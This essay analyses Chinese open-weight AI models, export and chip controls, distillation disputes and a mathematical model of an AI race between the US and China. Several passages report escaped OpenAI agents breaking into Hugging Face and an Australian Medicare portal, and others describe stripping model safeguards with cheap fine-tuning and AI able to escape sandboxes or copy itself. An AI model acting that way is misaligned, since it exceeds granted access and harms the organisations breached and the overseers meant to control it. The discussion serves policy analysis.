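Limited resources explain somewhat more. Safety work needs staff, and filters need computing power that Chinese companies also want for training and for serving customers. But Alibaba and ByteDance are large companies, and limited resources can't explain why Alibaba didn't answer a questionnaire. DeepSeek will be a useful test now that it has much more money. If its next models are much more capable but just as easy to jailbreak, a lack of money was not the main problem.

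Trailing American companies may also make Chinese developers and officials less worried. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) reports that several Chinese experts expect American companies to encounter new dangers first, which would give Beijing time to react. Z.ai's behaviour is consistent with this, since it delayed a release only when its model's cyber abilities were close to the American frontier. But the American warning may come after a Chinese company has already published a model with the same problem.

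Open release best explains the part of the gap that better training can't remove, and an American open model would have the same problem. But it doesn't explain the poor results of unaltered models such as R1-0528. Those look more like a matter of priorities, which a developer can change fairly quickly, as GLM-5.2 suggests. Testing ByteDance's closed models against American closed ones, with each company's filters on, would help show how much of the gap remains when neither side publishes its weights.

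## What follows from publishing the weights of strong models?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the developer and its government lose control of most later decisions about the model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Six weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3. No order from the US or Chinese government could switch K3 off in the same way, because the copies run on other people's computers.

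### What publication changes

After releasing a closed model, its developer can still retrain it, add a filter or close an abuser's account. Once the weights are published, a corrected version helps only the people who choose to download it, and the developer can't see what anyone does with the old one.

Users can also remove the safeguards. Training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests by adjusting the same weights that produce its other behavior, so a little more training on examples of compliance can undo the refusals. In a November report with the House Select Committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) put the cost of removing the safeguards from Zhipu's newest open model at a few thousand dollars of compute. Both committees have Republican chairmen who want to restrict Chinese models.

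Publishing weights also makes national rules much less effective. Zhipu must follow Chinese law, and so must any company that offers its GLM models to the Chinese public, but a person in Brazil who downloads GLM has to follow only Brazilian law. The model's safety then depends on its users, including the most careless ones, whatever China required at launch.

Criminals already use Chinese models. In October 2026, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, Ding and Anderson report in Bloomberg's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. The House Homeland Security Committee describes breaches at several large South Korean banks around the end of September, in which the attacker used a Chinese penetration-testing tool (software that looks for a network's weak points) powered by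 a DeepSeek model. These cases don't prove that open weights enabled the attacks, since criminals can also use DeepSeek through its API.

A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing model weights changes little for China's own security. He said most people lack the compute to run the largest models on a threatening scale, and the United States, which has the compute, already has stronger models. Webster adds that an attacker also needs skill, because the people who used Mythos to find old software flaws were experts with Anthropic's resources. Both arguments should reassure a national government more than a hospital, because an attacker who wants to break into one poorly defended network doesn't need to serve millions of users and can rent enough hardware to run one copy of a model for a few days.

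### What open models are good for

A researcher who has the weights can look inside a model, alter it and repeat a test without the developer's permission. CAISI, for example, could run DeepSeek's models on its own machines without needing the company's cooperation.

Users of open-weight models also depend less on their supplier. Anthropic's customers lost two models in June because of a government order that had nothing to do with them. A company running its own copy of Qwen can't lose it that way. Open weights can also help defenders respond to cyberattacks. Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in its response to a July break-in by escaped OpenAI agents, according to *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026), a commentary that opposes a US crackdown.

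Most businesses probably care more about price. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports from the House inquiry that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. A token is the unit of text that AI companies charge for. In August 2026, 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open models, most of them Chinese. Their share of the whole American market may be different, because OpenRouter's figure leaves out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and companies that run open models on their own servers.

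Cheap models should help poorer countries most, and Cheung and Wang report quick uptake across Africa and Latin America. But Webster notes that the most capable models can need hardware worth millions of dollars to run at full capacity. Many users in these countries will therefore have to choose a smaller model or pay a hosting company, which can cut them off much as Anthropic did.

### Why Chinese companies publish

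Three days after unveiling K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American. A company that can't serve all its customers gives up less revenue by letting others host its model, and the attention helps it find investors and staff.

Publishing weights also helps Chinese companies reach American customers who don't trust their APIs. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said in an interview cited by Cheung and Wang that a Chinese company has to be open to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API". An American company that has the weights can use a Chinese model without sending its data to China.

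Publishing weights benefits the Chinese state in other ways. Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to a published model, which weakens Nvidia's hold on developers. Government offices, banks and the army can run the model offline on classified data, with no foreign supplier who could cut them off. But neither benefit requires publication, because Beijing could have a company give private copies to ministries and chipmakers. Beijing would, however, lose foreign users and a reputation for generosity if the weights stayed private.

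Xi Jinping called for "open source and openness" in his July speech in Shanghai. AI Under Heaven, a newsletter on Chinese AI, points out that this slogan dates from the 2017 national plan and covers sharing research in general, so Xi wasn't promising that the best models would always be open. In the same speech he asked for better measures against loss of control.

Some companies already withhold their models' weights. ByteDance keeps Doubao closed, while Alibaba has gone back and forth. It sold the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API, which Webster attributes to business reasons, since Alibaba wants customers for its own large cloud service. It then published the weights of Qwen 3.8 Max but asked outside hosts for a share of their revenue. By November 2026, according to Ding and Anderson, it had unveiled another flagship without weights. The government had just proposed export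 controls, so it is harder to tell whether Alibaba withheld these weights for business or political reasons.

### The release of Kimi K3

Moonshot released K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights later that month. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, a competitor of Moonshot, wrote the next day that he was surprised Beijing still allowed a company to publish such a capable model. Many people with no stake in a competitor were surprised too.

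The US government reacted before Moonshot released K3's weights. Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, claimed that the company had broken US export controls by using Nvidia chips to develop the model. By 24 July, Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) was discussing a possible American ban on Chinese models and threats of sanctions over stolen intellectual property.

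The British and American testers published their results on 23 July, including the finding that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. Outsiders had therefore found a serious problem in the eleven days between the model's launch and the publication of its weights, but nobody fixed it in that time. Moonshot put the weights online four days after the results came out, and Beijing chose not to stop the upload, although it could have.

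The debate in Washington then intensified. On 28 July, Forlini reported in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) that President Trump's advisers were considering a ban to prevent a crippling cyber incident and protect the American lead. On 31 July, two committee chairmen extended their inquiry into American companies' use of Chinese models, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026).

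Officials in Beijing were weighing the competitiveness of Chinese models against cybersecurity and controllability, according to a discussion on the Sinica Podcast. On the day the weights came out, a commentary account run by state broadcaster CCTV explained to a general audience why the strongest models might need tighter rules.

### How long do defenders have?

Open models trail the best closed ones by some months. Supporters of open release can argue that this makes them safer, because a new danger first appears in a model whose developer controls access, and defenders can prepare before everyone has it. The ability to build complete cyber exploits without human help is a good test of this argument because the main dates are known:

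- April 2026: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview. It withholds the model from general release and gives selected organisations access for defensive work.
- About 28 August: Zhipu publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 after its two-week delay.
- September: An American frontier developer reports that Zhipu's newest open model can build complete exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview.

Defenders had four to five months. The House Homeland Security Committee gives the figure as five, but it counts to the September finding, when the weights were already public. The claim that the two models are comparable also comes from a company that probably competes with Zhipu. The lag of six to seven months that Epoch AI reports on cyber tasks would put the same event in October or November.

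Suppose a software company gets access to Mythos Preview in mid-April and finds a serious flaw in its own product a month later. If it needs three months to write and test a fix, it can release the update in mid-August, which gives its customers two weeks to install it before the weights of GLM-5.3 appear. A large cloud company can do that, but a hospital that has to check every update against its medical equipment may not. An organisation whose suppliers weren't on Anthropic's list starts even later.

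More recent evidence doesn't suggest a longer window. In November 2026, Colville reported in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that a new Moonshot model came within a few points of Mythos 5, which had been available in June, on an important cyber benchmark. Moonshot had removed dangerous cyber data from the model's training, but this evidently didn't remove the ability. A model that is very good at programming can probably work out a lot about hacking for itself.

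The delay argument is much weaker for biology. A software company can patch a flaw, but no comparable fix exists for a new pathogen, and five months is very little time to develop, test and distribute a vaccine. The argument also depends on an American company discovering the danger first and telling others. If a Chinese open model were the first to reach a dangerous capability, defenders would get no warning.

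### Tiered governance

Chinese scholars have proposed treating models differently according to their importance, an approach known as tiered governance. Chen Bing of Nankai University presented a version with three tiers at a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May 2026, as Cheung and Wang describe:

- Developers could publish basic, general-purpose technology after a filing with regulators.
- Strategic and frontier technology would need a security assessment and would fall under export controls.
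- Developers would in principle not publish core technology that affects national security, or would share it only within a strictly controlled group.

Huang Li, another scholar, wants a list of models that nobody may publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make parts of a biological or chemical weapon. This is closer to what safety requires than Chen's tiers, which depend partly on how valuable a technology is to China. A small chemistry model could be dangerous without having any strategic value.

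The government had begun to consider limits by early July, before K3 came out. The Ministry of Commerce met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss restricting the most advanced models, both closed and open. Officials also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as national security offences. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* cautions that the Reuters report on these meetings relied on three unnamed sources, and that the limits might apply only to future models.

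### The October export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's export control list. The proposal, Announcement 48, would ban some exports and require a licence for others.

The ban would cover AI that is very good at writing and running malicious code, evading cyber defences, escaping sandboxes (closed test environments) or copying itself. Colville writes in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that it would also cover models trained on "core data", meaning data whose leak could gravely threaten political security, the economy or social order.

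A large model would need a licence if it meets any one of three conditions, which ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) examines closely:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations. As of 20 October no released Chinese model was thought to have reached this level, and the largest had used about a fifth of it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Kimi K3 and three other Chinese models do.
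- It ranks among the world's top ten on a recognised measure. The measures include performance, usage and even safety, so a model could need a licence partly because it is unusually safe.

China's proposed export controls would not cover technology that is already public through open release or academic papers, a ministry spokesperson said in Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, so the published weights of K3 would be exempt. Shivam (2026) notes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that foreign customers could still use Chinese models through APIs, websites and apps without a licence. New open releases that need a licence would get an "automatic" one, and the ministry says companies could go ahead as soon as they register.

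It is unclear how automatic this will be, because China has no established procedure for automatic licences on technology. Colville says they usually take ten working days for physical goods, and thinks the main aim is to monitor releases. The Indian Express' *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* argues that there is a stronger motive, which is to keep foreigners dependent on Chinese providers. The draft requires a licence for weights, which foreigners can use without a Chinese provider, but not for API access. It also covers chip designs and large computing clusters, which pose no comparable risk of misuse. Safety is clearly one purpose of the controls, but they would also give Beijing leverage over other countries.

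For catastrophic risks, the proposed ban on AI with strong offensive cyber abilities matters more than the licences. Automatic licensing is available for restricted technology, but not for AI covered by the ban. If the final rules keep the ban, Zhipu might not be allowed to publish a successor to GLM-5.3. That would be the first clear case of China putting the danger of a model's abilities ahead of the benefits of openness.

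The draft was open for comment until 15 November, but companies must already register exports of the listed technologies, including some exports that began before the announcement. The draft also gives developers a reason to publish quickly, since the final rules should not apply to anything made public before they come out. But companies have also become more careful. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent, like Moonshot, reduced the cyber functions of its latest model, Hy4, before releasing it in November.

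### What Washington can do

The United States can't require a Chinese company to keep its weights private, and even the strictest US export rule exempted published weights. The outgoing Biden administration issued that rule in January 2025, requiring licences to export the weights of advanced closed models. The Trump administration withdrew it before it took effect.

Most American proposals deal with who may use Chinese models in the United States. The defence bill of December 2025 ordered DeepSeek's models removed from Pentagon systems within 30 days, according to Lawfare. An order made public in October 2026 removed DeepSeek from civilian federal agencies. The House Homeland Security Committee's November report proposes banning all Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work. It also proposes removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, as Yeni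 Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports.

A government can enforce such rules in its own offices, but a general ban would be much harder to enforce. The coding company Cursor, for example, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Customers bought Composer 2 from an American company, and under a ban regulators would have to decide how much retraining makes a Chinese model American. Cursor has told the committees that it may phase out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

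The other approach is to compete. The committees want a national programme that would give American developers of open models public computing power, shared testing facilities and lawful access to American frontier models for training. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Strong American open models would reduce dependence on China, but they would do nothing about misuse, because a criminal can strip the safeguards from an American model just as cheaply as from a Chinese one.

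### Should governments restrict open models?

The best argument for restriction is that publication can't be undone. A government that blocks a harmless model by mistake can allow its release a few months later, though the delay somewhat hurts businesses and researchers, but it can't correct the mistake of allowing a dangerous one. That second mistake has become much more likely than it was in 2025, because open models are now reaching the level of systems that Anthropic thought too dangerous for general release.

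This argument is about publishing weights, but an American ban on Chinese models would come after the weights were published. It would burden the companies that obey it, but not attackers. Chatham House argues that a ban controls who may have AI rather than what AI does, and that it would hurt American start-ups most. The committees also worry that Chinese models contain faults that ordinary tests may miss. Uren finds this part of their report "a bit handwavy", since any AI system could have such faults, and points out that the delivery company DoorDash already treats everything its models produce as untrusted. That is sensible for food delivery, but a power company has good reason to be stricter because it has more to lose.

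Opponents of restriction also rightly point out that keeping weights closed didn't prevent the most alarming incident of the year. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from OpenAI, an American company that publishes few of its weights. But OpenAI could shut the agents down once it found them. If thousands of people had been running copies of the same model, shutting down one group of agents would have done little to stop the others.

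A narrow rule would meet most of the objections on both sides. Before publishing a strong model, developers would test it for cyber and biological misuse with its safeguards removed, because some users will run it that way. They would publish the models that pass and keep the others behind an API until defenders have had time to prepare. Chinese companies could adopt the rule voluntarily, but a lab that held back a popular model would lose users to a rival that didn't, so the rule would work better if Beijing imposed it. The October draft contains the beginnings of such a rule. Its effect will depend largely on how good at hacking a model must be before the draft's ban applies, and on whether officials will enforce the ban against a company as important to them as DeepSeek.

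## Does competition with China weaken safety elsewhere?

A company that spends three months testing a new model gives its competitors three months to catch up. If it fears them enough, it may test less, and they may then do the same. Many American officials and executives believe China puts the United States in this position. Some of them want to hold China back so that American companies have time to be careful. Their critics reply that fear of China harms safety more than China's progress does.

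### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

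A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the two teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers the other team's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can win only by going below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost s − Δ to the second team, because that is its chance of avoiding a disaster. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team will therefore cut its precautions if:

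s − Δ > s(1 − e), or more simply, s > Δ/e

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without giving the second team a reason to do this. It therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |

In the first row, a leader that chose a safety level of 0.6 would lose, because the second team could win with a level just under 0.4. Winning that way is worth more to the second team than the 0.3 it gets from letting the leader win. If the leader chose 0.4 instead, winning and letting the leader win would each be worth 0.2 to the second team, so it would gain nothing by cutting its precautions.

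The formula supports both widening the lead and reducing enmity, two policies that usually have different advocates. Doubling the lead raises the leader's safety level as much as halving the enmity does. But a policy that doubles both, taking the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 and enmity from 0.5 to 1, leaves the leader's safety level at 0.4.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge leaving out uncertainty about capabilities and safety, varying levels of enmity between teams, and how a race develops over time. Two other omissions matter more for China. In the model, a team can't learn from the one ahead of it, whereas Chinese developers learn a lot from American AI models. The model also counts only the winner's precautions, but a Chinese lab that never takes the lead can still publish the weights of a dangerous AI model.

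The effect of information on safety is also less clear than the model suggests. In that model, with two teams, maximum enmity and capabilities between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is one half if nobody knows any team's capability and two thirds if everyone knows them all. By contrast, a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, described in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), suggests that secrecy can make it harder to slow down. Two firms share the risk of a disaster and choose how fast to advance. They keep racing if the risk is low but not if it is high, and a slower pace is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden. Secrecy may therefore lower the risk while everyone is racing but raise it once they try to stop.

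*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people playing a short race game made more unsafe choices when they were behind. If this applies to AI labs, a policy that keeps China behind could make Chinese labs less careful. But the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and unsafe choices in the game could harm only the player who made them.

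### What American leaders say and do about China

American technology companies used China as an argument against regulation long before Chinese models were close to the frontier. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win "the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen argued in an essay against AI safety regulation that Chinese dominance was the greatest risk.

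Trump now makes the argument himself. In September 2026 he said that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, *AI slow down*, 2026). He also described the calls to slow AI as a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States (KNBA, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). He would probably have opposed strict rules even without China, since he also called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when business leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them (The New Indian Express, *Who gets to set AI's speed?*). Despite the rivalry, he signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors at the end of that month.

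Anthropic's safety policy used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This is close to the leader's strategy in the race model, where a team is only as safe as its lead allows. However, the change is weak evidence that competition with China in particular weakens safety, because Anthropic's closest competitors are American, and it wouldn't have a large lead over OpenAI even if there were no Chinese labs.

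On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes putting outside evaluators inside each frontier company, agreeing limits among companies in democracies, and then trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, without halting training, and he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

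Amodei also asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China, crack down on smuggling and prevent unauthorised distillation, so that democracies keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. The New Indian Express sees an unresolved tension between slowing down and widening the lead, but the two are compatible in the race model. If China kept going, a delay of a year or two could erase the American lead of four to eight months, so the US would need a larger lead to slow down as Amodei proposes without falling behind.

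*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a paper from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, suggests a weakness in this plan. In its model, losing control can harm a country more than winning would benefit it, so pausing can be in its own interest. In one outcome, the leading country pauses while the one behind races to overtake it. According to The New Indian Express, that situation ends when the trailing country becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it gets fewer chips. TC260's latest framework suggests that this fear is already growing in China, and detailed information about American accidents might increase it. But by the newspaper's count, Amodei spent three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

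Beijing's response was hostile. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. These replies were mainly aimed at the attempt to contain China, and Guo supported stronger safeguards that same month. We can't infer from them how Beijing would respond to a slowdown that didn't keep China in second place.

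### What would slowing down cost?

Several analysts think the United States can be more careful without losing to China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from November 2025, estimates that the safety rules people were proposing would affect the race by perhaps 1% or 2%. The estimate excludes a long pause, which most supporters want both countries to join.

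In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) considers a larger slowdown. He estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China and that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese one. Research speed doesn't rise in proportion to compute, so he estimates that the American lab would do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. American labs could therefore give up some of their lead to improve safety and security and still be able to match China's pace. The Institute for Progress's ratio of 16 to 1 for the top labs would strengthen his argument, but the difference between the two ratios shows how uncertain these figures are.

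Parrack adds that rushing can itself cause delays. OpenAI lost weeks to months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. Those pauses also show that competition with China doesn't always prevent an American company from stopping.

ChinaTalk argues that slowing American AI development would also slow China's, because Chinese labs gain from following closely behind. They can copy methods that American labs have already proved and buy training data more cheaply a few months later. If American companies delayed the release of each new model by another six months, Chinese labs would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the American lead might stay the same or even grow. Delaying releases would do little to prevent a loss of control inside an American lab, which could keep building more capable models in the meantime. Limits on compute or on automated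 research would address that danger better, but they would reduce the American lead more.

### Chip controls as a safety policy

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency responsible for US chip controls, said the rules of October 2022 and October 2023 restricted chips "critical for military advantage". The United States didn't introduce the controls for AI safety, but the safety argument for them is that slower Chinese progress gives American developers more time. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, supports extending the American lead for this reason and to give Washington more leverage in negotiations.

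McGuire, who led AI policy toward China on President Biden's National Security Council, claims in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that much tighter controls could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. He doesn't show how he arrived at these figures, which look optimistic beside the Institute for Progress's estimate of 13 months without distillation. A lead of 18 months would also require the compute gap to grow.

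The controls have probably slowed China down. McGuire writes that China would produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026, and Chinese companies describe the controls as their biggest constraint. China has narrowed the gap in model performance since the controls began, but it might have caught up faster without them.

Extra time improves safety only if someone uses it for safety work. Chip controls don't require American companies to test a model for longer, and a company could use ten extra months to compete with OpenAI or Google instead. This is the biggest weakness in treating the controls as a safety policy. Amodei partly addresses it by combining the controls with outside evaluators and limits on the pace of development.

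The Trump administration has also made a large exception for Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not the company's best. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), the January 2026 rules allow sales if the US government receives a share of the revenue and the chips pass through the United States for testing. By May, Washington had reportedly approved around ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each.

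None of these chips had arrived in China by 25 May. Trump said the Chinese "chose not to" buy them because they wanted to develop their own. Researchers at Fudan University also blame the American conditions, saying Beijing worried that testing the chips in the United States could allow tampering. Beijing's reluctance has so far limited the effect of an exception that would otherwise undermine the case for the controls.

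### Rented and smuggled chips

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could still rent them abroad. The October 2023 rule banned exports to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" based in China, but it didn't clearly cover chips that a Chinese company used over the internet in a foreign data centre. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became leading importers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

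A BIS rule in force since 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. Suppliers now need a licence to provide chips to a data centre that will give companies based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a US measure of chip power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. The rule applies worldwide, and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that it can also cover chips that are already installed.

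Besides restricting the rental of computing power, the rule requires a data centre to get a licence if it uses remote access to train models for Chinese companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Operators that already exceed the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, so it is too early to know how much computing power Chinese labs will lose.

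The rule may also face legal problems. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was outside its export rules, and it supported a bill that would give it authority over remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that support suggests BIS thought it needed a new law. BIS now says the 2023 rule already prohibited such services.

The new rule is also hard to reconcile with the H200 exception. A Chinese company with approval could buy up to 75,000 H200s, which is 100 times the number it can rent abroad before the supplier needs a licence. Purchases and larger rentals both need official permission, but a government that mainly wanted to slow China down would be unlikely to offer permission on that scale, so revenue and trade relations clearly matter too.

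Companies can get around both sets of rules by smuggling chips. The new rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil because BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. In September, however, NDTV reported that the administration had avoided harsher measures against smuggling through Southeast Asia. One reason is that China could restrict exports of rare earths, which American weapons makers need. The new rule could also increase smuggling, because companies that could rent chips had less reason to smuggle them.

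### The dispute over distillation

Chinese developers can also benefit from American compute without acquiring American chips, by training their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. Shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the White House science office accused groups mainly based in China of "industrial-scale campaigns" to do this. In September, three US security agencies called the campaigns "aggressive, malicious". KNBA reported that China's commerce ministry replied that the charges were groundless, that many AI companies use distillation, and that the United States wanted a monopoly.

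The ministry is right that the technique is common. Companies often use their own large models to train smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about doing this with someone else's model without permission. The most detailed accusations come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it names. In February it reported 16 million exchanges between Chinese companies and its models, about 13 million of them by MiniMax. In September it attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba. These totals suggest a large effort, but they don't measure how much the resulting models improved.

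Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect attempts to extract it. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these defences have reduced the amount of data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. In China, resellers offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some also sell their customers' conversations as training data.

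Hiding the reasoning also works less well for coding agents, because the customer still sees the code and the steps the agent takes. A Chinese lab can learn from those and check the results by running tests. This matters for safety because a model that codes well on its own can also help develop cyberattacks or its successor. If American companies can't protect these abilities, they will lose part of the lead that chip controls are supposed to create.

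### How the controls could backfire

Critics argue that the controls increase distrust, speed up China's drive for self-sufficiency and encourage Chinese labs to publish their weights. The evidence differs for each claim.

Distrust between the two countries has also affected their talks on AI safety. In 2024, at their only official AI dialogue under Biden, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. McGuire thinks this shows that Beijing treats safety talks as a way to get technology. But the meeting also supports the critics, since the controls became a major topic at a meeting about safety. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American institute, asked KNBA what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if Washington also restricted China's access to frontier compute.

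US export controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have preferred Nvidia. Chinese AI chips accounted for more than 41% of shipments in their home market in 2025, and DeepSeek V4 can run on several of them, according to Fudan University. However, a larger share of a restricted market doesn't mean China has enough chips, and Beijing wanted technological independence before 2022. The controls probably accelerated this policy, but they have also forced Chinese labs to use weaker chips for several years.

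If tighter chip controls leave more Chinese labs short of chips, as Moonshot was when it released Kimi K3, more of them may publish their model weights. This could increase the risk of misuse, even though the controls are meant to give defenders time to address it. But Chinese labs also have other reasons to publish, so they might continue even if they had more chips.

In the race model, the controls improve safety only if they widen the lead proportionally more than they increase enmity. Estimates of the lead are rough, and nobody has a good measure of enmity.

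### Is the race story itself the danger?

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how early American worries about the misuse of AI in general turned into a focus on China. Two Chinese scholars covered in AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (May 2026) argue that this way of thinking is itself dangerous. Xiao Qian says that describing AI development as a race increases mistrust, creates incentives that conflict with safety, and hides how much the two countries depend on each other to develop AI. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University says that each country's search for security through a technological lead may, paradoxically, make both less secure.

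The race model helps show why this could be true. Enmity between teams is fixed in the model, but in practice it can change with what leaders tell each other. Washington regards its chip controls as defensive, while Beijing sees them as an attempt to hold China back and invests in its own chips. American officials can then point to that investment as proof that China is racing. Both governments may have responded reasonably to what they saw, but their responses leave them with more to fear.

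Leaders can also exaggerate the value of winning. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". Someone who believes this will accept a high risk of disaster to stay ahead. Analysts still disagree about whether Beijing is pursuing general AI with any urgency, so American officials could take that risk even though China isn't racing to build it.

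*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a related argument against treating the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the best choice whatever the other side does. Racing makes the other side more likely to race, so a country that accounts for this may do better by holding back. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks.

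Xiao's most practical warning is that a government could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack. Two months after she gave it, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The company's agents also got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia, an American ally. If they had entered a Chinese hospital network instead, officials in Beijing who thought they were in a race for survival might not have accepted that it was an accident.

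The main objection to Xiao and Cai is that the rivalry would remain even if everyone stopped calling it a race. China and the United States have conflicting military interests, and their companies compete for customers. If Washington adopted a friendlier tone and lifted its chip controls, Beijing might use the chips to catch up without doing anything more for safety. McGuire thinks it would, because he believes the Chinese government worries more about falling behind than about criminals or terrorists misusing AI.

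The scholars' proposals would also benefit Chinese companies. Cai, for example, warns against using AI security to justify restrictions on open models and cloud services. Anthropic likewise has a commercial interest in the chip controls that Amodei supports. These interests don't make either of them wrong, but they are a reason to look for evidence that doesn't come from either side.

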